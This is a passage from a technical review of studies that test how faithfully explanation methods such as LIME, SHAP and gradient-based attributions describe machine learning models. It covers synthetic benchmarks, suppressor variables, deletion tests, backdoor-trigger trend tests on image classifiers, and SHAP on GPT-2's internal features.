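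A seemingly minor change in data preparation also changed which method scored higher. When the researchers rescaled continuous features to run from 0 to 1 instead of standardising them, LIME's average correlation on logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15, while SHAP's stayed at 0.40. The models' accuracy hardly changed. On Naïve Bayes, the choice of scaling made little difference.

### A recall of 0.99 and a recall of 0.19

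The two studies by Velmurugan's team seem to have conflicting results for the same case. Both used a decision tree trained on Adult Income, with the same 104 features and 10,977 training cases, and both trees had an F1 or accuracy of 0.82. SHAP's recall was 0.99 in 2021 and 0.19 in 2023, and LIME's was 0.76 and 0.15.

The main reason is the number of features that counted as the explanation. In 2021 it was 17, enough to include almost everything on a typical path. In 2023 the 5 per cent rule often left only one or two. SHAP's precision in 2023 was 1.00, so every feature it selected was on the path. If the rule usually selects one feature and the path contains about five, recall can't be much more than 0.2, however good the explanation is. The 2023 paper's claim that LIME and SHAP generally fail to identify all the important features therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. A user who looked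 at the top 17 features of a SHAP explanation for this tree would find nearly all the important ones.

The studies also differ on whether LIME performs worse with many features. In the 2021 study, LIME had lower recall on the two largest datasets, but Velmurugan and colleagues found no such relationship in 2023. They suggested that averaging five explanations had reduced LIME's instability, or that the many categorical columns in the largest datasets had helped. Averaging probably doesn't explain the difference, because the 2021 study averaged ten explanations and still found lower recall.

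The cut-off is the more likely explanation here too. In 2021, LIME's precision on Adult Income was 0.96, so it identified the most important features reliably and made errors only further down the list. A rule that keeps one or two features will not detect those errors. Rank correlation covers the whole list, and in the 2023 data it shows signs of the same weakness. LIME's three lowest correlations on decision trees were 0.19 on Student Results (58 features), 0.20 on Mushroom (117 features) and 0.24 on Adult Income (104 features). SHAP scored between 0.48 and 0.59 on the same trees. On linear and logistic regressions for these datasets, LIME's correlations were between 0.75 and 0.91, so having many features seems to hurt LIME on trees but not on linear models.

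Velmurugan's team went on to examine the effect of such evaluation settings in 2024.

### Interactions between features

Linear regression and the log odds of Naïve Bayes have no interactions, so the effect of one feature never depends on another. Neural networks usually have many. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also generated 2,000 formulas, such as x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, and used each as a transparent model. They varied the number of features, the number of interactions and how many features each interaction involved. Every method's error increased with all three. SHAP remained the most accurate and again beat SHAPR by a wide margin. LIME failed to produce explanations for a substantial share of the formulas. The larger formulas it could handle were the simpler ones, which is why it appears to improve as the number of features grows.

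Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that does badly on these formulas should not be expected to do well on a typical neural network, whose interactions are more numerous and more complex. Velmurugan and colleagues (2023) and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues point out that doing well on simple models is weaker evidence, because a method may explain them accurately and still fail on complex ones.

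Interactions also make the correct explanation harder to define. If a model contains the term x₁x₂, the formula doesn't determine how much of the term's value to attribute to each feature. Carmichael and Scheirer avoid this problem by comparing the sum of a method's scores for the two features with the value of the term. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, an explanation that gives each feature 3 and one that gives all 6 to x₁ would both count as perfect.

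## Tests on synthetic data with known answers

Carmichael and Scheirer could vary the number of interactions because they generated their own formulas. Researchers who study models that nobody can read can get similar control by constructing the training data. They write the rule that determines the labels, generate examples, train an ordinary random forest or neural network on them, and check whether an explanation identifies the features in the rule.

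Real datasets differ in many ways, so comparing them, as Velmurugan and colleagues did, cannot isolate the effect of any one property. With synthetic data, a researcher can raise the correlation between two features without changing anything else.

### Strings generated by a grammar

On real data, two explanation methods can disagree with no way to tell which is right. In *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021) trained a random forest to recognise poisonous mushrooms. The LIME and SHAP explanations named different top features for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data.

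They therefore generated strings of symbols from a grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols until only 0s and 1s remain. Each position in the string is a feature. A string is positive if the grammar applied any one of its final rules, the ones that write 0s and 1s, more than a set number of times. In one example, these rules write the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the threshold is two. The string 11000000 uses the pair 00 three times, so it is positive, and the correct explanation is its last six symbols. The string 11000110 uses each pair once, so it is negative. The decisive symbols can be anywhere in the string, so no fixed position reveals whether it is positive.

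Yalcin and colleagues scored each explanation by the share of its k highest-ranked symbols that belonged to the correct explanation (k was usually eight). They measured complexity by the number of rules in the grammar, leaving out rules that only erase a symbol. The example grammar has ten. They generated datasets of 10,000 strings from grammars with 20 to 60 rules, trained a random forest of 100 trees on each dataset, and explained its predictions with LIME and TreeSHAP. The table shows how strongly each result correlated with the number of rules. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive string a higher score than a random negative one.

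| Result | Length 20 | Length 25 | Length 30 | Length 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier AUC | −0.88 | −0.76 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| SHAP accuracy | −0.97 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.88 |
| LIME accuracy | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.53 | −0.45 |

Classification and explanation both got worse as the grammars grew. SHAP was more accurate than LIME in every setting, by 37 per cent on average in this experiment and by 49 per cent when the strings used four symbols instead of two. Another experiment varied the number of strings from 1,000 to 5,000. SHAP's average lead there was 26 per cent, and SHAP improved with more data while LIME hardly did.

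SHAP was consistently the better choice for random forests on data of this kind, which is evidence against the claim that no method ever outperforms the others. Its lead may not carry over to other models, because TreeSHAP has a built-in advantage on trees.

The effect of complexity is harder to interpret. Yalcin and colleagues proved that their answers are correct if every final rule produces a different sequence and all the sequences have the same length. The two-symbol strings of length 25 and 35 cannot have met this condition. With a threshold of eight, only sequences one symbol long would fit into these strings often enough. There could then be only two final rules, one producing 0 and the other 1, and one of them would always pass the threshold, so every string would be positive. But the datasets contained many negative strings, so some rules must have produced the same sequence or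 sequences of different lengths. The same string can then be positive or negative depending on which rules produced it. Larger grammars probably have more of these overlaps, so the number of rules may partly measure noise in the labels.

### Accurate models and faithful explanations

Yalcin and colleagues also found that explanations were more accurate when the classifier was more accurate. The correlation between AUC and explanation accuracy averaged 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME, although they scored explanations only for strings that the classifier had correctly labelled positive.

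These tests don't show that accurate models get more faithful explanations, because the answer key describes the rule behind the labels, and a classifier with a low AUC has not fully learned that rule. Suppose the label depends on x₁, but the model has learned a chance pattern in x₂ instead. An explanation that names x₂ would score zero even though it is faithful to the model, and an unfaithful one that names x₁ would get full marks.

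The main objection to using synthetic data to test faithfulness is that a model may not learn what the researchers built into the data. Akhavan Rahnama argues that nothing guarantees it will, and that explanations must be true to the model rather than to the process that generated the data. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises the same objection, and *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which deep networks did not necessarily use the important features of synthetic datasets.

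Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (2025) describes 4,082 datasets with 48 features each, created by combining 12 rules that range from a simple linear rule to interleaving half-circles. Each rule labels its own group of rows. Moustafa trained a standard model on every dataset, ranked the datasets by the model's performance, and kept 11 that ranged from the easiest to the hardest. The model learned the rules worst in the hardest datasets, so a faithful explanation should match the answer key least well there. The model also cannot determine which rule applies to a row unless the features indicate the row's group. Moustafa's preliminary comparison of LIME with anchors suggested that complexity affects fidelity, but he published no scores.

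Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, compared explanations with the model instead of the data. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, so the model is itself an explicit formula. One copy of a language model (Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters) describes the formula in words, and a second copy reconstructs a formula from the description. The description passes if the two formulas' outputs never differ by more than 2 per cent of the target's standard deviation on 200 test inputs. If it fails, the first copy writes a more detailed one. There are five levels of detail, from a sentence about the overall trend to a term-by-term account.

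Of 250 runs, 84 per cent produced a description that passed. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the data that the formula explains, and the nodes are its operators, variables and constants.

| Dataset | R² of the formula | Nodes | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #2 | 0.997 | 3 | 100% |
| Synthetic polynomial | 0.990 | 7 | 88% |
| Friedman #1 | 0.70–0.79 | 12–17 | 62% |
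| Diabetes | 0.40–0.45 | 9–13 | 80% |
| Synthetic trigonometric | 0.12–0.30 | 5–17 | 90% |

The formulas for the trigonometric data fitted poorly, yet the descriptions of them were faithful in 90 per cent of runs. The success rate was much lower for Friedman #1, where the fit was far better. This is compatible with the 2021 result because the two studies measured different things. Yalcin and colleagues measured agreement with the rule behind the data, which should fall when the model has not learned that rule, whereas Mayrhuber and colleagues measured agreement with the model, which need not fall. The studies are only loosely comparable, however, because the language model could read the formula, while LIME has to infer a model's behaviour from its outputs. A description that simply repeated the formula would also pass.

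Formula size was only weakly correlated with the level of detail needed (r = 0.28, explaining about 8 per cent of the variation). This is limited evidence that complexity hardly matters, because the largest formula had only 17 nodes, and in four of the five datasets the required level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas. The correlation also probably leaves out some of the hardest cases, because runs that never passed have no required level.

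A very accurate model can ignore features in the rule that generated its data. In Friedman #2, the true function is √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²), but the search always settled on x₁x₂, with an R² of 0.997. An explanation that named only x₁ and x₂ would be complete for this model, but a benchmark based on the data would give it a lower score for omitting x₀ and x₃.

Some benchmarks depend on this not happening. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, labelled each image with a function of the numbers of circles, squares and crosses in it. They assumed that a network that estimates this function correctly must have learned the function's weights. They then checked their ground truth against LIME's explanations, so it is a doubtful test of LIME.

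### Setting the correlation between features

Synthetic data can also be useful even if the model does not learn the intended rule. Researchers who know the distribution of the features can calculate what a model would output on average when some features are missing. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench for this purpose. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) still uses it to compare LIME and SHAP with networks that produce their own explanations.

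In the main experiments, the features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Given x₂, x₁ is therefore normal with mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ². On real data, researchers would have to estimate such conditional distributions from whatever similar rows exist, and 11 features already form 2,048 groups. When the distributions are known, the only remaining error comes from averaging over a finite number of samples.

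This lets researchers calculate the true Shapley values of a trained network, using averages that account for the correlation between features, and measure how closely an explanation matches them. They can also calculate other metrics that need the same averages exactly. The metric Liu and colleagues call faithfulness replaces each feature in turn with the values expected from the others, and correlates the change in output with the attributions. ROAR retrains the model after removing the features ranked highest, and infidelity is the error when the attributions are used to predict the effect of random noise. The table gives results for a neural network with ρ = 0.5. SHAPR is the version of SHAP that accounts for correlation, and MAPLE fits a local linear model to similar training examples.

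| Metric | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Shapley values | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| ROAR | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

SHAP and SHAPR beat LIME in every row, although the differences in ROAR and infidelity are within the variation between trials. The ranking is less stable on other data. Liu and colleagues also generated data that copied the correlations between features in a real wine-quality dataset. For a decision tree on these data, SHAPR agreed best with the true Shapley values, at 0.95, but its ROAR score of 0.55 was worse than the 0.70 for random scores. Correlation between features may be part of the reason, because a retrained model can recover much of the lost information from the features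 that remain.

Raising the correlation lowered most methods' faithfulness scores. For a neural network trained on linear data, most methods scored above 0.9 when ρ was 0, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90 per cent when ρ was 0.99. MAPLE's score stayed fairly steady on two kinds of non-linear data, so it improved relative to the others as correlation rose. MAPLE did much worse on a decision tree than on the other models, whereas SHAP, SHAPR and LIME performed similarly on all three model types.

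Part of this decline comes from the metric, which accounts for the correlation between features, while ordinary SHAP treats them as independent. In the earlier model 2x₁ + x₂, with ρ = 0.99 and the input (1.98, 2), the expected value of x₁ given x₂ is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. This is its actual value, so replacing x₁ changes nothing, while replacing x₂ changes the output by 0.04. Ordinary SHAP gives attributions of 3.96 and 2. These correctly state each feature's contribution, but they are in the opposite order to the changes in output, so SHAP gets the lowest possible score of −1.

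### Two SHAP values for one prediction

The two versions of SHAP differ in the same choice. The interventional version averages over the features independently, while the conditional version accounts for their correlation. In a simple example, a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and both features average 0 with a correlation of 0.8. For the input (1, 1), the interventional version gives all the credit to x₁ because x₂ never changes the output.

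The conditional version measures how much knowing each feature changes the expected output. When neither feature is known, the expected output is 0. Knowing that x₂ is 1 raises it to 0.8, because x₁ is then probably high too. x₂ adds 0.8 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.4. The remaining 0.6 goes to x₁.

| Correlation | Averaging independently | Respecting the correlation |
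|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 0.8 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the last row, the features always coincide, which is the case for which Günther and colleagues proved their limit on SHAP. Following earlier work, Liu and colleagues describe the independent version as better when an explanation should be "true to the model" and the other as better when it should be "true to the data". The independent version is appropriate for someone refused a loan, who wants to know what the model used. A biologist who wants to know which genes are related to a drug response may prefer the other, because it spreads credit over correlated features even if the model uses only one.

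If faithfulness means agreement with how the model uses its inputs, the version that treats the inputs as independent is the natural choice, but it has to run the model on pairs such as (1, −1), which hardly ever occur when the correlation is 0.8. Liu and colleagues' Shapley metric takes the correlation into account, which is why SHAPR beat SHAP on that metric, although it lost to SHAP in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests.

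### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can matter to a model without being related to what the model predicts. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. x₂ by itself is useless for predicting the signal, but x₁ − x₂ recovers it perfectly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women but is diagnosed from a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A model given a patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose more accurately, but a doctor who sees that sex influenced the prediction might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

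Both versions of SHAP give credit to a suppressor. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, then x₁ = 1 + 2 = 3, x₂ = 2 and the output is 3 − 2 = 1. When both features average 0, the version that treats them as independent gives SHAP values of 3 and −2. If signal and noise are also normally distributed with equal spread, half of x₁ is expected to be signal. The expected output is then 1.5 given x₁ alone and 0 given x₂ alone, so the version that accounts for the correlation gives SHAP values of 1.25 and −0.25. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive similar results for a two-feature classifier. They find that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals also involve the suppressor, as does a common perturbation test.

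In the 2021 experiment, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets for each of five signal strengths, with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in each dataset. The class affected pixels in the upper and lower left corners, and a noise pattern affected the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner could therefore help classification only by cancelling noise. The researchers trained linear classifiers and measured how often each explanation method ranked a pixel related to the class above one that was not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

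LIME and two methods that shuffle feature values levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. SHAP did moderately well. The best scores, close to 1 for the strongest signal, came from methods that use the correlations in the training data. One of these, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-feature example, x₂ has zero covariance with the output, so Pattern gives it a score of zero.

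Whether this makes Pattern better depends on what the explanation is for. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target, and they distinguish this from influence on the model. In this example, x₂ influences the model as much as x₁ does, since raising either by 1 changes the output by 1. An explanation that assigned no importance to patients' sex would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether a diagnostic model uses it. LIME's low score is therefore a reason not to read its explanations as findings about a disease, but it is not evidence that LIME is unfaithful.

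In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to non-linear problems. They hid shapes made of four blocks in 64-by-64-pixel images and applied 16 methods to linear models and two kinds of neural network. Smoothing the background, which turns some of its pixels into suppressors, lowered most scores. No method was best on every problem. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector, which does not use the model, beat nearly all the methods on two of the four problems.

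Their results also weaken the link between a network's accuracy and the correctness of its explanations. When the shapes could move and rotate on a smoothed background, a fully connected network classified 99.5 per cent of images correctly and a convolutional network 100 per cent, but explanations of the convolutional network matched the shapes much better. Either the methods explained the fully connected network less faithfully or that network relied more on the background, and an answer key based on the data cannot show which.

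*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method designed to remove the credit that suppressors receive. It first fits a local surrogate, as LIME does, then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output among training examples near the input. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on two of the non-linear problems from XAI-TRIS, although the edge detectors matched or beat it when shapes moved over a smoothed background. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against known answers, which a user with real data could not do.

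PatternLocal uses the surrogate's output instead of the true labels so that it explains the model rather than the task. It can still miss a feature that the model uses. In the paper's own three-feature example, the classifier is based on (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which depends directly on x₃, but PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero.

### Taking the answer from the trained model

Researchers can meet the main objection by building the model as well as the data. *AttributionLab* pairs synthetic data with networks whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they know which features the network uses. *XAI-Units* takes the same approach because many different models can fit the same data equally well. However, hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones.

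Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep the trained model and measure how much it relies on each part of the input. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts such as beaks and wings, and extend the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They define a part's true importance as the model's output for the complete input minus its output without that part. Because the data are synthetic, they can remove a wing without leaving a grey patch that the model has never seen. They tested nine explanation methods and found significant limitations.

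This answer key does describe the model, but it is calculated the same way as occlusion, by removing a whole part and measuring the change in output. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a bird has a certain beak, certain wings or both, and 0 otherwise. For a bird with both, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so the key gives each part an importance of zero, even though removing both would lower the output to 0. The Shapley rule gives each part 0.5, which the benchmark would count as an error.

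## Tests on deep networks of different size and with different data

The deep networks that people most want to explain have no known correct explanations to test against, unlike constructed data and hand-built models. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested ten explanation methods on such networks, separately varying the data, the size of the network and the settings of the method. The methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and two variants of it, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of it, DeepLIFT, occlusion, Kernel SHAP and LIME. The researchers first had to design new tests, because the usual one often gave random guesses better scores than explanations.

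### When random deletion beats the explanation

He and colleagues ran the usual perturbation test, which deletes words from the input, on a network that detects security flaws in program code. They used a piece of code that the network had classified as vulnerable with certainty. Deleting the fifth of the words that the gradient ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 72.33 percentage points. Deleting the top fifth according to Integrated Gradients lowered it by 72.39 points, and deleting a random fifth lowered it by 88.13 points. A random choice contains no information about the network, so something other than faithfulness must have determined the result. He and colleagues call this problem random dominance.

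The same thing happened with images. The tests used ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). The table shows the average fall in probability, in percentage points, after deleting 10 per cent of the pixels.

| Pixels deleted | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
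| Random | 1.0 | 64.6 | 67.4 |
| Top-ranked by the gradient | 20.8 | 53.1 | 68.5 |
| Top-ranked by Integrated Gradients | 58.1 | 51.4 | 67.3 |
| Top-ranked by occlusion | 75.7 | 40.6 | 63.6 |
| Top-ranked by Kernel SHAP | 62.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 |
| Top-ranked by LIME | 62.3 | 27.2 | 43.0 |

On CIFAR-10, random deletion beat all ten methods. On Tiny ImageNet, only the gradient beat random deletion, by about one point. Random deletion probably has so little effect on MNIST because most of each image is black, and deleting a black pixel leaves it black.

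He and colleagues think that deleting pixels produces images unlike any in the training data, and that the network reacts to the damage as well as to the missing information. A program for detecting unfamiliar inputs flagged 10 per cent of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 64 per cent of the images with deleted pixels.

The ranking of the methods on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation. LIME and occlusion score patches of an image, so their top pixels tend to lie together and deleting them leaves a few solid holes, whereas random deletion scatters specks across the image. In another test, He and colleagues pasted the top-ranked pixels onto a black image and measured how far the probability rose. Kernel SHAP and LIME, which had come last in the deletion test, came first in this one, with rises of 15 and 13 points. No other method reached 6. Both results would follow if scattered specks easily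 confuse the network and it can recognise an object only from connected pixels.

### Comparing an explanation with a known change

He and colleagues therefore designed three "trend tests" that avoid damaging the input. In each test, they change the model or the input in a known way and check whether the explanation changes with it.

Two of the tests use a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network. The researchers added a small white square to the corner of 5 per cent of the training images and gave them all the same wrong label. After training on CIFAR-10, the network assigned that label to 99.6 per cent of images with the square. An explanation of these predictions should therefore highlight the square.

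| Test | What changes | Trend in the model | Trend in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving model with backdoor | The network, saved at intervals as it learns the backdoor | Probability of the backdoor label | Share of the square covered by the top 10% of pixels |
| Partial trigger | The input, which contains between 10% and 100% of the square | Probability of the backdoor label | Share of the square covered by the top 10% of pixels |
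| Evolving model | The network, saved at intervals during ordinary training | Change in training error between saved versions | Share of top pixels that change between saved versions |

The score is the correlation between the two trends. In one example of the first test, the gradient scored 0.979 and LIME 0.607. In an example of the partial-trigger test, Integrated Gradients scored 0.948 and the gradient −0.880.

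The gradient may score negatively because it measures sensitivity. Once most of the square is visible, the network is nearly certain of the label, so small changes to those pixels barely affect its output and their gradients can shrink. The gradient would then describe the network's sensitivity correctly but still score badly on the test. The partial-trigger test favours methods that measure contributions, for the same reason that resetting a feature to zero favoured SHAP in the two-feature model.

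A correlation also doesn't measure how much of the square an explanation covers. If the probability rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, an explanation that covers 2, 3 and 4 per cent of the square gets the same perfect score as one that covers 0, 50 and 100 per cent. Each trend has only about 5 to 11 points, and two curves that both rise will usually correlate strongly, whatever makes them rise. For example, the numbers 1 to 5 and their squares have a correlation of 0.98.

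He and colleagues checked the trend tests on a network they had trained on images of aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. The network classified 90 per cent of bare backgrounds correctly but only 58 per cent of objects without a background, so it relied mostly on the background. The smoothed version of Integrated Gradients did better than the original on the trend tests for this network. Its explanations also matched the background more closely, with a similarity of 0.81 against 0.25, where 1 means identical. This supports the trend tests, but the check compared only two methods on one network.

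### Data, network size and settings

On MNIST, the best average scores over the three trend tests were 0.86 for the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, 0.82 for Integrated Gradients itself and 0.75 for occlusion. The same three methods led on CIFAR-10, where the smoothed version and occlusion both scored 0.71 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.62. On Tiny ImageNet, most methods did well, but LIME and Kernel SHAP came last. He and colleagues attribute this to larger errors when a method samples altered inputs and fits a simple model to a network trained on complex data. The plain gradient, however, was more faithful on Tiny ImageNet than on the simpler datasets.

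To vary the network instead, they trained four classifiers on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 94.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 7.0 million | 95.2% |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 94.8% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 94.5% |

Integrated Gradients, its smoothed version and occlusion did well on all four networks. He and colleagues conclude that model complexity affects faithfulness less than data complexity does.

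The comparison is uneven, though, because the datasets range from grey digits to photographs in 200 classes, while all four networks are modern image classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on the same task. Their parameter counts differ by a factor of ten, but parameter count is a weak proxy for how intricate a function is, so the networks may have learned similarly intricate functions. The datasets also differ in image size, colour, number of classes and how well the network learned them (98 per cent accuracy on MNIST, 65.5 per cent on Tiny ImageNet), so the study cannot show which of these differences affected the explanations.

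LIME's faithfulness also depended on its settings. On CIFAR-10, it rose as He and colleagues divided the image into more patches and took more samples, and it levelled off at about 70 patches and 500 samples. The DeepFaith comparison used only 10 samples. A larger and more detailed image may need more patches and samples, so some of LIME's decline on Tiny ImageNet could come from unsuitable settings rather than directly from the more complex data.

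Integrated Gradients was less stable on data other than images. It averaged 0.82 on film reviews but only 0.45 on the program code, a small correlation on He and colleagues' scale. It also did poorly on a detector of malicious PDF files whose 135 inputs are all yes-or-no features. The smoothed version scored 0.63 on the PDF detector, but 0.49 on the reviews and 0.30 on the code. Occlusion took too long to run on Android programs, which can contain up to 150,000 instructions.

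### Smoothing a gradient explains a different function

How sharply a network's output changes with its input would be a better measure of complexity than parameter count. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, using networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The switch at zero is abrupt, so the network's function consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and the gradient jumps when the input crosses one.

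Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth version, ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. They argue mathematically that, for data such as images in which neighbouring pixels are similar, a function with sharper changes has a gradient map with more fine detail. On this account, the speckle in a gradient map accurately describes the network, which Smilkov and colleagues had acknowledged as possible.

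The paper measures speckle by splitting the map into patterns of different fineness, as a sound can be split into pitches, and taking their average frequency. For a convolutional network trained on photographs, this average was 0.390 (in the paper's units) with ReLU and 0.202 with the rounded version of ReLU at β = 0.9. The two networks have the same number of parameters, so a parameter count would not reveal this difference. Adding layers had little effect on how quickly the fine detail died away.

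SmoothGrad removes speckle without retraining the network. It computes the gradient of a smoothed function, the network's output averaged over noisy copies of the input, so the explanation is exact for that function but not for the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the smoothed function, summed over the data.

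For the wiggly function from the proofs, x + 0.001·sin(5000x), the squared difference between the gradient and the smoothed slope of about 1 is 25·cos²(5000x). This averages 12.5, so the gap under this definition is large even though the function and its smoothed version are almost identical. But the smoothed gradient is often more useful. At x = 0 the true gradient is 6, which predicts that raising x by 0.1 will raise the output by 0.6. The actual rise is about 0.1, as the smoothed gradient predicts. The gap therefore measures error about infinitely small changes, and a user who cares about larger ones may prefer the smoothed explanation. The example also illustrates the theorem that a gradient is informative only if it changes slowly.

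The substitute is usually implicit, so researchers cannot calculate the gap directly. Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate it as the difference in average frequency between the plain gradient map and the map a method produces. The table gives this estimate, averaged over 1,000 images. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches.

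| Method | ReLU network | Rounded version | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

SmoothGrad changed the ReLU network's map about 20 times as much as the rounded network's map, which had little speckle to remove.

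However, a low score in this table is weak evidence of faithfulness. The estimate compares only how fine the detail is on average, so a map of random speckle with the right fineness would score zero. The plain gradient scores zero by definition. Integrated Gradients scores close to zero even though it reports contributions rather than sensitivities. A high score is more informative because it shows that a method has removed detail that was present in the gradient.

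This helps reconcile the study with the trend tests, in which a smoothed method did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding a white square to an image is a large change, and smoothing can make an explanation more accurate about how a network responds to large changes but less accurate about how it responds to tiny ones.

### SHAP on features inside a language model

The explanations so far concern a model's inputs. Researchers also want to know which internal features of a language model affect its output. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features respond to a recognisable concept, but that does not show how they affect the output.

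In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained two classifiers on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones: a logistic regression, which is linear, and a multilayer network with 32 hidden units. They then used SHAP to score the features in each classifier.

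To test the scores, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects. "Importance" ignores the sign of the effect and "direction" includes it.

| Classifier | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
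| Linear | Classifier's weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Multilayer | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Multilayer | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP agreed modestly with the measured effects for importance. Its correlations for direction were not statistically significant, while the plain weights of the linear classifier did much better. Switching from a linear to a multilayer classifier made almost no difference, although a network with 32 hidden units is not much more complex than a linear one.

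At least for the linear classifier, SHAP failed on direction because Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 reviews, not because its explanations were unfaithful. For a linear model, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those reviews and its mean in the background data. Both sets are random samples of the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign random. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.50 in the background but 0.49 in the explained reviews. Its average SHAP value is −0.02, although the feature pushes every prediction towards "positive".

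SHAP values for single sentences avoid this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated them for 100 sentences and compared them with the effect of switching features off. Among the features active in each sentence, the average correlation on direction was 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the multilayer one. These correlations are higher than those for the averaged values but still weak.

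The test also involves different models, since SHAP explained the classifiers and the interventions changed GPT-2. A classifier may rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word, so SHAP could be perfectly faithful to the classifier and still disagree with the measured effect. The low correlations are a good reason not to use SHAP values from such a classifier as a guide to GPT-2, but they do not show that SHAP misdescribed the classifier.

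On the multilayer classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, well above their correlations with the measured effects. Agreement between the methods therefore could not replace testing them against the measured effects.

### Attributions for larger language models

GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and few studies have compared attributions across language models of different sizes. In two that did, the leading method stayed the same as the model grew.

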